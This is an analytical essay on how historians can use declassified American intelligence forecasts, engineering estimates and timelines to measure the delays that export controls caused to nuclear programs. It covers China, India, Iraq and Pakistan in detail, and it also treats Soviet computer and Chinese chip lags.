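Intelligence analysts forecast dates for particular programs, whereas the Union Carbide engineers estimated schedules for whole classes of countries. The analysts usually had little information, and the American government has since released many of their forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s. If analysts made a forecast shortly before a supplier cut a country off, a historian can use it as the counterfactual, an estimate of when the program would have finished with continued supply. The historian then counts the gap between the forecast and actual dates as delay.

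The most authoritative American forecasts are National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) coordinated for all the intelligence agencies during the Cold War. In April 1957, the State Department's senior intelligence official requested the first NIE on the spread of nuclear weapons, asking the director of the CIA which countries might build a bomb next (National Security Archive, 2005). The agencies answered in June and then wrote a new estimate almost every year. Embassies sent information, the agencies drafted contributions, and the US Intelligence Board, where the agencies were represented, approved the text. The agencies wrote Special NIEs to answer narrower or more urgent questions.

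Agencies could record a dissent, but drafting by committee still made some judgments unclear. A 1963 estimate predicted in one paragraph that a nuclear bomb would not significantly change Chinese policy, and in the next that China would adopt a more assertive tone. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected to the contradiction.

### What the gap contains

The gap between a forecast and an outcome has two parts:

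actual date − forecast date = delay + (date without denial − forecast date)

The gap between the forecast date and the actual date includes the forecast's own error. Suppose analysts predict a test in 1968, suppliers then withdraw, and the country tests in 1973, five years later than predicted. If the program would have tested in 1971 with its suppliers still in place, the withdrawal caused only two of those years. The other three are there because the analysts were too optimistic about the program.

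The method therefore needs forecasts that were as likely to be too late as too early, so that the errors average out. They must also have assumed continued supply. If analysts had already allowed for a cut-off, their date includes the delay, and subtracting that date from the actual one removes the effect the historian wants to measure. Forecast and outcome must refer to the same milestone, and nothing else that affects the schedule, such as a famine or a change of leader, can have intervened.

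### Five forecasts and what followed

| Program | American forecast | Outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Bomb most likely in 1953 | Test in 1949 | 4 years early |
| China | In January 1960: no test before 1963–64 without substantial Soviet aid | Test in October 1964 | Up to 1 year late |
| India | In October 1964: probable decision to build weapons "within the next few years" | "Peaceful" test in 1974 | About 7 years late, if "few" means three |
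| Iraq | In October 2002: weapon in 2007–09 unless it got bomb material abroad | Program had ended in 1991 | Undefined |
| Iran | In November 2007: able to make enough uranium for a bomb in about 2010–15 | Close to that ability by 2015, but no test | None for the material, undefined for a bomb |

American intelligence agencies forecast a Soviet bomb in 1953, four years too late. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* also records that Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted 20 years and that President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never succeed. The United States was sharing nothing and the forecasters expected no American help, so the four-year gap is almost entirely forecasting error. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson introduces a book by the historian Vince Houghton, who attributes the agencies' failure to a less centralized intelligence effort than the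 one Groves had run against Germany.

India is a useful check on the method because its main suppliers had not yet cut it off. Days after China's first test in October 1964, American agencies wrote that "the chances are better than even that India will decide to develop nuclear weapons" within a few years. In January 1966 they still thought an Indian program likely in the next several years. According to the National Security Archive, India took almost ten years to decide to develop and test a device, and considerably longer to turn it into a weapon. The gap arose because the analysts misjudged what Indian leaders would decide. Treating it as delay would attribute about seven years to supplier denial, in a period when Canada and the United States were still helping India's nuclear program.

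Forecasts about Iran have the same weakness. The 2007 estimate concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in the autumn of 2003. Its forecast of 2010–15 was for when Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and it was reasonable, since by 2015 American officials thought Iran could do this in two or three months. But a government can keep enriching uranium after it halts weapon design, so the absence of a test by 2015 doesn't show that export controls delayed a bomb. By 2007 Iran had also been buying on the black market for years, so the forecast already included the effects of export controls up to then. Comparing it with later events could measure, at most, the effect of tightening the controls further.

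### How many years analysts added for China

China is the best case for this method because American analysts forecast its first test both before and after Soviet technicians left in mid-1960.

| Forecast made | Expected first test |
|---|---|
| January 1960 | Not before 1963–64 without substantial Soviet aid |
| Apparently November 1960 | 1963 |
| April 1962 | Early 1963 at best, probably after 1963 |
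| July 1963 | Early 1964 at best, late 1964 or 1965 with normal difficulties |
| August 1964 | After the end of 1964 |

The CIA's *Chinese Communist Nuclear Weapons Program* (January 1960) forecast that China would not be able to test before 1963–64 without substantial Soviet aid, and gave no date for a program with such aid. The forecast came before the Soviet withdrawal but did not assume that Soviet help would continue. Analysts had found no evidence that the Soviet Union was supplying bomb material, weapons information or a reactor for making plutonium. China tested in October 1964, so this was a fairly good forecast of a program without much help.

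The same document mentions a forecast that assumed generous Soviet supply. *U.S. News and World Report*, citing intelligence sources in Hong Kong, had predicted a Chinese test in late 1961 or early 1962 and reported that the Soviet Union had handed over bomb material. China tested almost three years later than predicted, which is within the four-year ceiling set by the date of the Soviet departure. But the CIA had no evidence of the transfer on which the forecast depended.

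After the withdrawal, analysts at first added no delay to their forecast. Flames, in *Warsaw Report on Chinese Nuclear Weapons Activities*, a State Department memorandum apparently written in November 1960, reported that the agencies had reviewed the evidence and still considered 1963 the most likely date. The memorandum acknowledged a "severe cut back" in Soviet aid that might stall the program for some time. The agencies were slow to recognize how complete the break was, and their September 1960 estimate still treated Soviet help with weapons as possible, although Moscow had already ended it. Only naval intelligence dissented.

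Even a forecast that explicitly assumes continued supply can mislead. The U.S. intelligence community's *Communist China in 1971* (1961) specifies in a footnote that its projections assume Soviet cooperation "at somewhere near the present level." Analysts wrote it in September 1961, more than a year after the Soviet technicians had left, so the present level was probably close to nothing. The estimate therefore probably can't serve as the forecast with Soviet help that the method needs.

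In April 1962, the U.S. intelligence community's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* pushed the expected date of China's first nuclear test beyond 1963, "perhaps by as much as several years." Analysts thought both the nuclear and missile programs had advanced far enough by 1960 that a complete halt in Soviet aid would delay them but not end them. In July 1963, the agencies forecast a test in late 1964 or 1965, one to two years later than the 1963 date they had reaffirmed in 1960.

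That increase of one to two years is the closest these documents come to a contemporary estimate of the delay, but the Soviet departure does not explain all of it. The analysts of 1962 also cited China's shortage of scientists and thought the economic retrenchment of 1961 might have affected the weapons programs. The U.S. intelligence community's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) says the withdrawal "greatly retarded" the nuclear program, but it also draws on new aerial photographs of a small reactor at Baotou that probably could not have started up before early 1962. The analysts allowed a year to irradiate the reactor's fuel and another nine to twelve months to extract the plutonium and build a device, which put the earliest possible test in early 1964. A forecast can therefore change because analysts have learned more about a program, even when the program has not slowed.

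### The right date for the wrong reasons

The forecasts came close to the date of China's test but were wrong about the device's fissile material. Analysts expected plutonium from Baotou because they thought the unfinished enrichment plant at Lanzhou could not produce weapons-grade uranium until 1966 at the earliest, and more likely 1968 or 1969. The device China exploded on October 16, 1964, used uranium. In *The Chinese Test*, Hughes (1964) admitted to the Secretary of State that the earlier estimates had not anticipated this capability.

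The forecast for weapons-grade uranium was at least two years too late, and four or five years too late by the analysts' preferred dates. The analysts were too pessimistic about enrichment and mistakenly focused on plutonium, but these errors happened to produce nearly the right year for the test.

The analysts' mistake about the uranium also distorted their last forecast. In August 1964, photographs showed a test site at Lop Nor that could be ready in about two months. The U.S. intelligence community's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) acknowledged that preparing the site without a device nearly ready would be odd. But analysts now believed the Baotou reactor had started no earlier than late 1963 and so could not supply a plutonium device before mid-1965. They allowed that China might have another source of material but concluded that the test would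 come after the end of the year, and China carried it out seven weeks later.

### Two studies that disagree about the usual error

A historian could correct for forecasting errors if they usually ran in one direction. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, examines intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build a nuclear weapon. They found that the United States overestimated programs more often than it underestimated them or got them right, mainly for policy-related reasons. *Weapons grade*, Geoff Koch's 2010 magazine article on Montgomery's research, reports nine overestimates among 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

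Alexander Bollfrass reached a very different result by comparing American, British, West German and East German intelligence on nuclear programs during the Cold War. In about 2018, he reported on the political science website Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while those of the two German services were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

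If analysts overestimated a program, they expected it to finish too soon, so the gap between forecast and outcome exaggerates the delay and the estimate should be revised down. The estimate should be revised up if they underestimated the program, because the gap then understates the delay and can even be negative, as in the Soviet case.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. Montgomery counts countries, whereas Bollfrass counts individual estimates. If 950 of 1,000 estimates were right, 45 were too low and five were too high, accuracy would be 95%, with nine underestimates for every overestimate. But if the five overestimates concerned five different countries, and most of the 45 underestimates concerned three or four, a count by country could still find more overestimated programs than underestimated ones. Many correct estimates may also have been easy because they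 concerned countries with little interest in a bomb.

Later evidence can also change whether a forecast counts as an error. Montgomery thought in 2010 that American warnings about uranium enrichment in North Korea had come after policy hardened, and that the evidence for a developed program was dubious. That November, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern enrichment plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. The warnings may still have gone beyond the evidence available when analysts first gave them, but the example supports a pattern of overestimation much less than it seemed to.

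Bollfrass found that intelligence was typically less accurate on programs that imported heavily, even though analysts might be expected to track foreign purchases more easily than domestic work. Suppliers can delay these programs the most, so forecasts are probably least reliable where they matter most for estimating the effect of supplier denial.

### Accuracy about dates

It is easier to predict whether a country wants a bomb than when it will have one. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines close to 200 American assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80% of those specific enough to test were correct. An assessment counted as correct if analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened in the stated period, or gave it worse than even odds and it did not.

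Accuracy improved after the first two estimates. In 1957 and 1958, analysts expressed 14 testable judgments as certainties, and six were right. From 1960 to 1966, 29 of 31 such judgments were right. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. In the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, he considers whether new spy satellites could explain it, but finds that the satellites mostly photographed countries other than those where the assessments had improved.

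Forecasts usually covered ten years, which is too broad a period for measuring a delay of three or four. When analysts gave a more specific period, their judgments were about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct, after adjustment for other differences. Of 18 assessments of India, 15 counted as correct, even though the agencies had expected India to decide to build weapons years earlier than it did. A good record of judging intentions is therefore weak support for using a forecast date as a counterfactual.

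*Long range subjective probability* (2016) analyzes forecasts from 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and finds that specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not changes in national borders. This makes an expert forecast of proliferation better than a guess, but the advantage could come entirely from knowing which countries to worry about.

The forecasts' date errors are about as large as the delays historians want to measure. The Soviet forecast was off by four years, and the forecast for Chinese uranium by two to five. The estimated delays from denial were at most three years for Britain and four for China, and three to five for a withheld centrifuge design.

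Suppose forecasts have no bias and their errors have a standard deviation of four years, so about two-thirds of forecasts fall within four years of the truth. If a program then finishes five years after its forecast date, the 95% range for the delay runs from roughly minus three years to 13. Narrowing the range to two years either side of the average would require averaging 16 independent cases. Of the five programs in the first table, only China's has dated American forecasts from just before and after a major supplier left.

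Analysts' date ranges may understate the uncertainty. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence, draws on more than 60,000 probability judgments by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. If officials are too sure of their judgments, a historian who treats a forecast of "1963–64" as the full range of plausible dates will also be too sure of how long export controls delayed the program.

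### When a warning makes itself look wrong

Governments commission forecasts partly so that they can act on them. If analysts warn that a country will have a bomb in eight years, suppliers may tighten their controls and the country may need eleven. The forecast then looks three years too early, although it may have been right about what would have happened without the new controls.

A Union Carbide report on centrifuges in February 1960 prompted the Atomic Energy Commission to brief the rest of the American government that month and then negotiate a voluntary secrecy arrangement with West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, which was in place by early 1961 (Burr 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*). John McCone, the commission's chairman, doubted that secrecy could contain the technology but thought it "worth trying." The arrangement may be one reason the countries in the report did not build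 bombs with centrifuges on the predicted schedules. Most of them also never tried, so we cannot judge the accuracy of the schedules from their record.

A forecast that prompts new controls can still be used to measure the delay they cause, provided it assumed that controls would stay as they were. Scholars can underestimate the delay, however, if they correct the forecast by the average error of past forecasts, because that error may itself include delays from new controls. Suppose analysts correctly expect each of ten programs to take eight years under existing controls. Five of the forecasts prompt new controls that add three years, and the other five prompt none. On average, the programs finish a year and a half after their forecast dates. A historian who treated that average as the analysts' usual bias and subtracted it would find a delay of only one and a half years in the five programs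 under new controls, half the true figure.

Measuring bias only in programs that suppliers did not restrict would avoid this mistake but could introduce another. Governments are more likely to act on alarming forecasts, and a forecast may be alarming because it exaggerates. The problem is worse if, as Montgomery believes, existing policy distorts analysis. If officials who favor controls get forecasts that support controls, the forecast dates will be too early, and every gap between forecast and actual dates will overstate the delay the controls caused.

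Historians can at least try to establish which forecasts led to action. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) describes a two-year project in which more than 50 officials and analysts helped reconstruct eight cases, including India and Pakistan, to find out when intelligence prompted nonproliferation measures and why it sometimes did not. If no official acted on a forecast, its error cannot be due to controls it prompted.

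### What inspectors found in Iraq

The records and equipment of a program that has ended are better evidence than a forecast because they show how the work was going. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to disclose its nuclear weapons work and admit international inspectors. The inspectors found that Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, the magnetic isotope separators that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project. Foreign intelligence agencies had largely missed this effort, so any prewar forecast they made of when Iraq would have a bomb left out one of its main routes to building one.

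In September 1991, inspectors found documents on weapon design in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days to stop them from taking the papers. More records emerged in 1995 after Hussein Kamel defected. They showed that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started a crash program to make one bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied years earlier. The 1990 embargo could not have denied Iraq material it already had, although it might have delayed other parts of the work.

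An analyst can use records like these to work out whether a refused purchase delayed the whole program. Suppose a supplier refuses to sell a machine in March 1988, and the program gets a substitute in December 1989. The analyst can establish the 21-month wait from purchase files, and may be able to tell from workshop logs whether the team that needed the machine stood idle or was still struggling with something else. If the refusal delayed the team's task by only four months, it delayed the bomb by no more than that, unless the setback caused further problems. A forecast gives only a finishing date, so an analyst can't use it to separate the effect of a missing machine from that of bad management or a political decision.

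Inspectors can also check claims of progress against equipment. This mattered in Iraq because scientists had reason to tell their superiors what they wanted to hear, as Kamel's centrifuge engineer did. The calutrons, the centrifuges and the tiny amount of weapons-grade uranium Iraq had made are harder to exaggerate than a written report.

Records still do not show what would have happened if suppliers had been willing to sell. Hymans and Kampani both had the evidence from Iraq, but they disagree about why the program failed. Their disagreement is narrower than one between two forecasters would be, because both have to explain the same failed machines and missed dates.

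Forecasts can go wrong quickly once inspectors leave, as the American estimate of October 2002 did. Inspectors had been out of Iraq for nearly four years when analysts judged that the country was rebuilding its nuclear program and could have a weapon in 2007 to 2009 without getting bomb material abroad. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. A historian who relied on the 2002 forecast could have credited sanctions or the war with preventing an Iraqi bomb, even though Iraq was not building one.

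Bollfrass found that intelligence tended to be more accurate where inspections were stricter, even when inspectors only checked the accounts of declared sites. But Iraq built its calutrons in the 1980s while international inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. Inspectors in 1991 could learn far more because the Security Council had given them the right to search sites Iraq had not declared.

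## Pakistan's program measured by four methods

In the late 1970s France withdrew from a reprocessing plant it had agreed to build in Pakistan, and the United States and Britain tried to block many of Pakistan's other purchases. Meanwhile, Pakistan obtained stolen centrifuge designs, bought parts from private firms and received help from China. The four methods give estimates of the delay to its program that range from zero to more than 50 years.

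### How Pakistan got its bomb

After Pakistan lost the 1971 war with India, its president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons. His government began negotiating with a French firm in 1973 for a reprocessing plant at Chashma, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). The plant would have let Pakistan extract plutonium from the spent fuel of its power reactor in Karachi. The Acronym Institute notes that after India's nuclear test in May 1974, suppliers suspended the technical help and tightened the lax export controls that had benefited India.

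The test also prompted A. Q. Khan, then working for Urenco in the Netherlands, to copy the company's centrifuge blueprints (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975, as Dutch authorities were growing suspicious, according to Simon & Schuster's *Peddling Peril*. The Nuclear Museum reports that he took charge of a new enrichment laboratory at Kahuta in 1976.

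France reconsidered supplying the reprocessing plant and proposed changing it to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium unsuitable for weapons. General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, refused, and France decided to withdraw. According to American documents, France made that decision in the first half of 1978. Pakistan announced the cancellation that August. Stewart's British sources date the first French message to Pakistan to March 1977. Whichever date is used, Pakistan had begun pursuing enrichment before it lost its French supplier.

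Khan's agents bought equipment from hundreds of companies in at least twenty countries, according to The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb*. Much of it was dual-use and not on any international control list. Britain's 1978 ban on exporting inverters came too late to stop a shipment, and Pakistani engineers soon learned to make inverters themselves. Secrecy also hindered the controls. NonproArchive's *Pages 42-50 from FCO 96959* (2023) describes British lists of centrifuge parts that left out some items to avoid revealing sensitive design information.

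By August 1981 the United States had sent other governments about 300 formal requests to stop sales to Pakistan. Richard Williamson, an American arms control official, judged the campaign "relatively successful," especially against enrichment, in a report published by the National Security Archive. He cited blocked shipments of Swiss centrifuge rotors and French bellows, the flexible joints in a rotor, although 1,000 bellows had already got through. The blocked sales he describes don't measure how much time Pakistan lost. American intelligence had been less hopeful in January 1979, when it thought export controls could only "marginally complicate" the program.

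The purchases continued, and American intelligence detected an upswing in 1982, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. In 1984 American customs agents arrested a Pakistani in Houston for trying to smuggle out krytrons, switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. By then the United States wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan and was reluctant to press it hard.

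China was the most important supplier that stayed outside the controls. *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) cites evidence in declassified CIA records that China agreed verbally in 1974 to help Pakistan develop a nuclear explosive. Khan met Chinese nuclear officials in Beijing in September 1976. According to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), Pakistan then helped China with enrichment, and China supplied uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. By Kroenig's account, China also transferred enrichment technology, a bomb design and highly enriched uranium between 1981 and 1986. The Carnegie Endowment describes the uranium as enough for two bombs. In November 1978, the State Department had told Britain it did not believe China would help Pakistan get the bomb.

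### When did Pakistan have a weapon?

Pakistan first tested a nuclear weapon in 1998 but could have built one much earlier. The National Security Archive, citing the analyst David Albright, reports that Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by 1983 and "cold tested" a device within the next two years, checking its components without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) gives a later date for the uranium, describing serious start-up problems at Kahuta and an American intelligence judgment that the plant first produced highly enriched uranium in 1986.

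Chinese uranium might explain the difference, since Pakistan could have held imported material before its own plant could make any. A CIA warning from August 1984 fits that explanation. The CIA judged that Pakistan could conduct a test in less than a year but was at least two years from producing significant amounts of bomb material (Burr, 2015, *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*).

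| Possible milestone | Date | Years from Bhutto's decision in 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough uranium for one weapon | 1983 | 11 |
| Highly enriched uranium from Kahuta | 1986 | 14 |
| Barely one weapon | 1987 | 15 |
| First assembled weapon, by Kroenig's coding | 1990 | 18 |
| Weapon that a fighter jet could deliver | 1995 | 23 |
| First explosive test | 1998 | 26 |

*Pakistan's Nuclear Program* argues that Pakistan may have been a covert nuclear power as early as 1979. This claim is hard to accept if "nuclear power" means having a weapon, because Kahuta did not start operating until the early 1980s and the reprocessing plant was unfinished.

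The later milestones partly reflect political restraint. In 1982 President Reagan warned Zia that the United States would cut off aid if Pakistan assembled or tested a device. Pakistan therefore had a reason to leave a weapon unassembled even if it had every part.

### Four calculations

**Timelines.** Pakistan took 18 years on Hymans's chart, 12 years longer than the average for countries that succeeded without sensitive assistance, but most of those countries were major industrial powers. India is a closer match because it was also poor and had many of the willing suppliers that Pakistan lost. India took ten years from the start of its program in 1964 to its first test.

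At India's pace, Pakistan would have had a device in 1982. That implies a delay of one to three years if measured to the cold tests of about 1983–85, five years to the single weapon of 1987, and eight years to Kroenig's date of 1990. These figures are probably too high, because India had produced its first plutonium in 1964, while Pakistan had no plant that could make bomb material in 1972. Even a well-supplied Pakistan might have needed more than ten years.

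**Hazard ratio.** Kroenig codes Pakistan as assisted from 1974 on, despite the French withdrawal, so his data can suggest only how much longer the program would have taken without help from any government. The results below apply his hazard ratio of 4.4 for states with weapons programs to the 16 years from 1974 to 1990. A higher shape means that the chance of success rises more steeply as a program ages.

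| Assumed shape | Years without help | Bomb without help | Years saved, help from 1974 | Years saved, help from 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | 70 | 2044 | 54 | 30 |
| 2 | 34 | 2008 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 26 | 2000 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 22 | 1996 | 6 | 3 |

The last column counts from the Chinese transfers, which is more realistic because France left before finishing its plant. Even with the shape fixed at 3 and the start at 1974, the 95% interval for the hazard ratio implies a saving of from less than a year to 25 years. The calculation is also partly circular, because Kroenig estimated the ratio from only three assisted successes, one of which was Pakistan. His list of state assistance excludes Khan's theft, so the hypothetical Pakistan without help still has the stolen blueprints.

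**Engineering.** According to the National Security Archive's summary, Union Carbide concluded in a 1964 study that the least industrialized countries, including Pakistan, could not succeed alone but could in about nine years with technical advisers, American knowledge and imported equipment. Pakistan obtained rough equivalents of all three from Chinese technicians, Urenco's blueprints and foreign firms.

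The estimate for a country with help is nine years to produce enough uranium for a weapon. Counting from 1976, when Khan took over the laboratory, that gives 1985. Pakistan had enough uranium at some point between 1983 and 1986, so it was between two years early and one year late. The engineers thought the same country could not produce that much without help.

Levin and colleagues did not foresee Pakistan's route. They expected a country in this class would probably choose plutonium if it wanted secrecy, because a power reactor was easier to explain than a centrifuge plant. If Kemp is right about the spread of industry, such a country could eventually have built a basic centrifuge on its own, though not necessarily by 1976.

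**Intelligence forecasts.** American analysts changed their estimates as they learned what Pakistan could buy.

| Forecast made | Expected date | What analysts assumed |
|---|---|---|
| August 1974 | Not before 1980 | Extensive foreign assistance |
| December 1975 | As early as 1978 | Access to a reprocessing plant |
| April 1978 | "Many years away" | Plutonium route, with the French deal in doubt |
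| January 1979 | Plutonium for one device by 1982, uranium test more likely in 1984 than 1983 | Secret centrifuge program |

The December 1975 forecast seems the most useful, because analysts made it before France withdrew and assumed that Pakistan would have a plant. Subtracting the forecast date of 1978 from 1983 or 1987 gives a delay of five or nine years. But 1978 was the earliest date the analysts considered technically feasible, not the date they thought likely. They gave similar dates for seven other countries, including Taiwan, Argentina and Yugoslavia, and only South Africa among those seven built a bomb.

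The April 1978 forecast has the opposite fault. CIA analysts thought the odds were against Pakistan going nuclear "perhaps for the next decade or longer," but they considered only plutonium and missed the centrifuges. Pakistan had a weapon about nine years later. Subtracting the forecast date from the actual date would suggest that losing the French plant sped up Pakistan's program.

By January 1979 the analysts knew about the enrichment program and the attempts to block its purchases. Their preferred date for a uranium test, 1984, was one year after Pakistan had enough material and three years before it had a weapon. That gap could include the effect of the later diplomatic campaign, but it could just as easily come from start-up problems at Kahuta. Khan's blueprints lacked the Dutch solution to a vibration that made centrifuges crash, so his engineers had to find their own.

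### Why the answers differ

| Method | Pakistan compared with | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | A program at India's pace | Cold test to assembled weapon, 1983–90 | 1 to 8 years late |
| Hazard ratio | Pakistan without state help | Assembled weapon, 1990 | 3 to 54 years saved |
| Engineering, with help | A poor country with designs, advisers and imports | Bomb material, 1983–86 | 2 years early to 1 year late |
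| Engineering, without help | A poor country working alone | Bomb material | No finishing date |
| 1975 forecast | The earliest feasible date with a reprocessing plant | Material or first weapon, 1983–87 | 5 to 9 years late |
| 1979 forecast | A centrifuge program already facing controls | Material or first weapon, 1983–87 | 1 year early to 3 years late |

Most of the disagreement comes from comparing Pakistan with different imaginary countries. To find the delay that suppliers caused, an analyst has to imagine a Pakistan that could buy what it wanted. Kroenig's ratio instead describes a Pakistan that governments refused to help, so it measures time saved by help that did arrive. The two quantities add up:

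delay under a watertight embargo = delay Pakistan actually suffered + years that leakage saved it

If denial cost Pakistan two years and leakage saved it six, a watertight embargo would have delayed it by eight.

Pakistan benefited from several kinds of leakage. Without Chinese aid, it would have lost its imported uranium and a proven bomb design, and Kroenig cites the view that it would have had great difficulty designing its type of weapon alone. How much time Khan's theft saved is less clear. Pakistan might have lost little time without the blueprints if Montgomery is right that a simpler centrifuge would have been quicker to develop. But if Union Carbide's engineers were right, it could not have built any centrifuge without foreign designs. Khan's European contacts also helped him find the companies that sold him parts.

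### Losing one route to the bomb

Khan's laboratory already existed when France withdrew, so the withdrawal did not push Pakistan into enrichment, but it left centrifuges as the only route likely to produce a bomb soon. The CIA had expected that losing the plant would sharply reduce the odds of any explosive program, but Pakistan kept working on both enrichment and plutonium. It looked for suppliers in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid to help finish the plant, and in 1987 it began building a reactor at Khushab to make plutonium. Hibbs reports that Western officials believed China was helping with the reactor, which could produce about ten kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, perhaps enough for one bomb.

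The plutonium route ran very late. Burr dates the completion of the reprocessing plant to 1990, which was 12 years after France withdrew, while another account cited by the National Security Archive describes an "empty shell" that stayed empty for decades. Enrichment supplied the material for the bomb first, so the late plant did not delay the bomb by 12 years.

If Pakistan had been well supplied, it would probably have had its first crude weapon between 1981 and 1985. India's pace suggests 1982, while Union Carbide's nine years give 1981 if counted from Bhutto's decision and 1985 if counted from Khan's laboratory. Pakistan actually reached that point between 1983 and 1987. The evidence is therefore consistent with a delay of zero to six years, and the midpoints of the two ranges suggest about two. Larger estimates rely either on later milestones, whose dates also reflect Pakistan's restraint,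 or on forecasts of the earliest possible date.

Denial may have done more to limit the size of Pakistan's arsenal. In July 1982, American intelligence estimated that Pakistan could have five to ten uranium weapons and five to ten plutonium weapons by the end of 1986, but in 1987 it had barely one weapon. Burr attributes the shortfall to a less efficient program than analysts had assumed, and Kahuta's problems support that explanation for the uranium weapons. The lack of plutonium weapons is easier to connect to France's decision, because the reprocessing plant at Chashma was still unfinished.

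## Technology gaps of Soviet computers and Chinese chips under export controls

For a weapons program, analysts can argue about when the first test would have taken place without export controls. Computers and chips improve every year, so there is no single date to compare. Analysts usually report how many years a country that can't buy the best ones lags behind the leader.

### From a lag to a delay

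An analyst can measure a lag by comparing the year the trailing country began making a product with the year the leader first made its equal. The Soviet Union's main computer family of the 1970s, the Ryad series, imitated IBM's System/360. IBM delivered its first System/360 machines in 1965, and Soviet factories began making Ryad machines in about 1972, so the lag was about seven years.

The estimated lag depends on what the analyst compares. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with the Kirin 9000S processor, made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* judged that the chip would have been near the front of the field in 2021, a lag of two years. One of its cores performed about as well as the same core in a 2022 chip from the American firm Qualcomm, a lag of one year. But SMIC used a 7-nanometer process, a generation of manufacturing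 that TSMC had used for phone chips since 2018, so the manufacturing lag was five years. The performance lag was shorter because Huawei's engineers had designed the chip well enough to make up for part of the gap in manufacturing.

A lag is the trailing country's date minus the leader's date. If an analyst works out the lag twice for the same milestone, once with export controls and once without, the leader's date cancels:

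delay = lag with controls − lag without controls

The lag with controls is therefore the longest possible delay, provided the country would not have overtaken the leader.

Subtracting the lag without controls from the lag with them misstates the delay if the controls change the leader's own pace. Suppose a Chinese firm reaches some process in 2026 under controls and would have reached it in 2023 without them, a delay of three years. The leader reached it in 2020, but if competition from the Chinese firm would have led its rivals to invest less, the leader might not have reached it until 2021 without controls. The lag is then six years with controls and two without, and the difference of four years overstates the delay by one year.

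### The Soviet lag in computers

In December 1988, a committee of the US National Research Council estimated that the Soviet Union was about five to ten years behind the West in many computer technologies. By then, CoCom had restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc for almost 40 years. Assuming the Soviet Union would not have overtaken the West without the controls, they had delayed it in these technologies by at most five to ten years.

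Central planning probably accounts for much of the lag. Soviet managers earned rewards for meeting output targets, and a factory that stopped to retool for a new model missed its targets. Customers had little power to switch suppliers. The Soviet car industry fell behind under this system even with a willing foreign supplier. Fiat helped build a factory that in 1970 began producing a version of a car Fiat had launched in 1966. The factory was still making close relatives of that car when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, so the lag had grown from four years to 25.

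Cars are only a rough guide to computers, because Soviet leaders cared more about military electronics than about family cars and gave military electronics better engineers and materials. Still, Soviet industry fell far behind in cars even though the West was willing to help it make them, so the whole computer lag cannot be treated as delay caused by export controls.

The case for the controls rested on what the Soviet Union lost without access to Western research. According to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 study of export controls, losing this access forced the Soviet Union to spend its own resources on military research and made its engineers more likely to pursue expensive dead ends that Western firms had already abandoned. Such dead ends can cause real delay, since a project that spends a year on each of two failed designs finishes two years later.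 The delay is shorter if the country can steal Western results.

The Soviet Union stole a great deal of Western technology. The academies' study drew on the Farewell papers, which a KGB officer passed to French intelligence in the early 1980s. The papers indicate that Soviet collectors met more than 3,500 requests from 12 industrial ministries for Western hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. The Soviet Union estimated that about 70% of the items its collectors acquired were under export control.

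That percentage is the controlled share of what the Soviet Union acquired, not the share of controlled goods that got through. It leaves out whatever the collectors failed to get. If they wanted 10,000 controlled items and obtained 2,500, along with 1,000 uncontrolled ones, about 70% of what they acquired would be controlled goods, even though the controls had stopped three-quarters of the controlled items they wanted.

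From 1981 to 1985, when the controls were stricter, controlled items made up about the same percentage of what the collectors acquired as before. A longer control list raises that percentage even if the collectors acquire the same things, so this doesn't show that tightening the controls failed.

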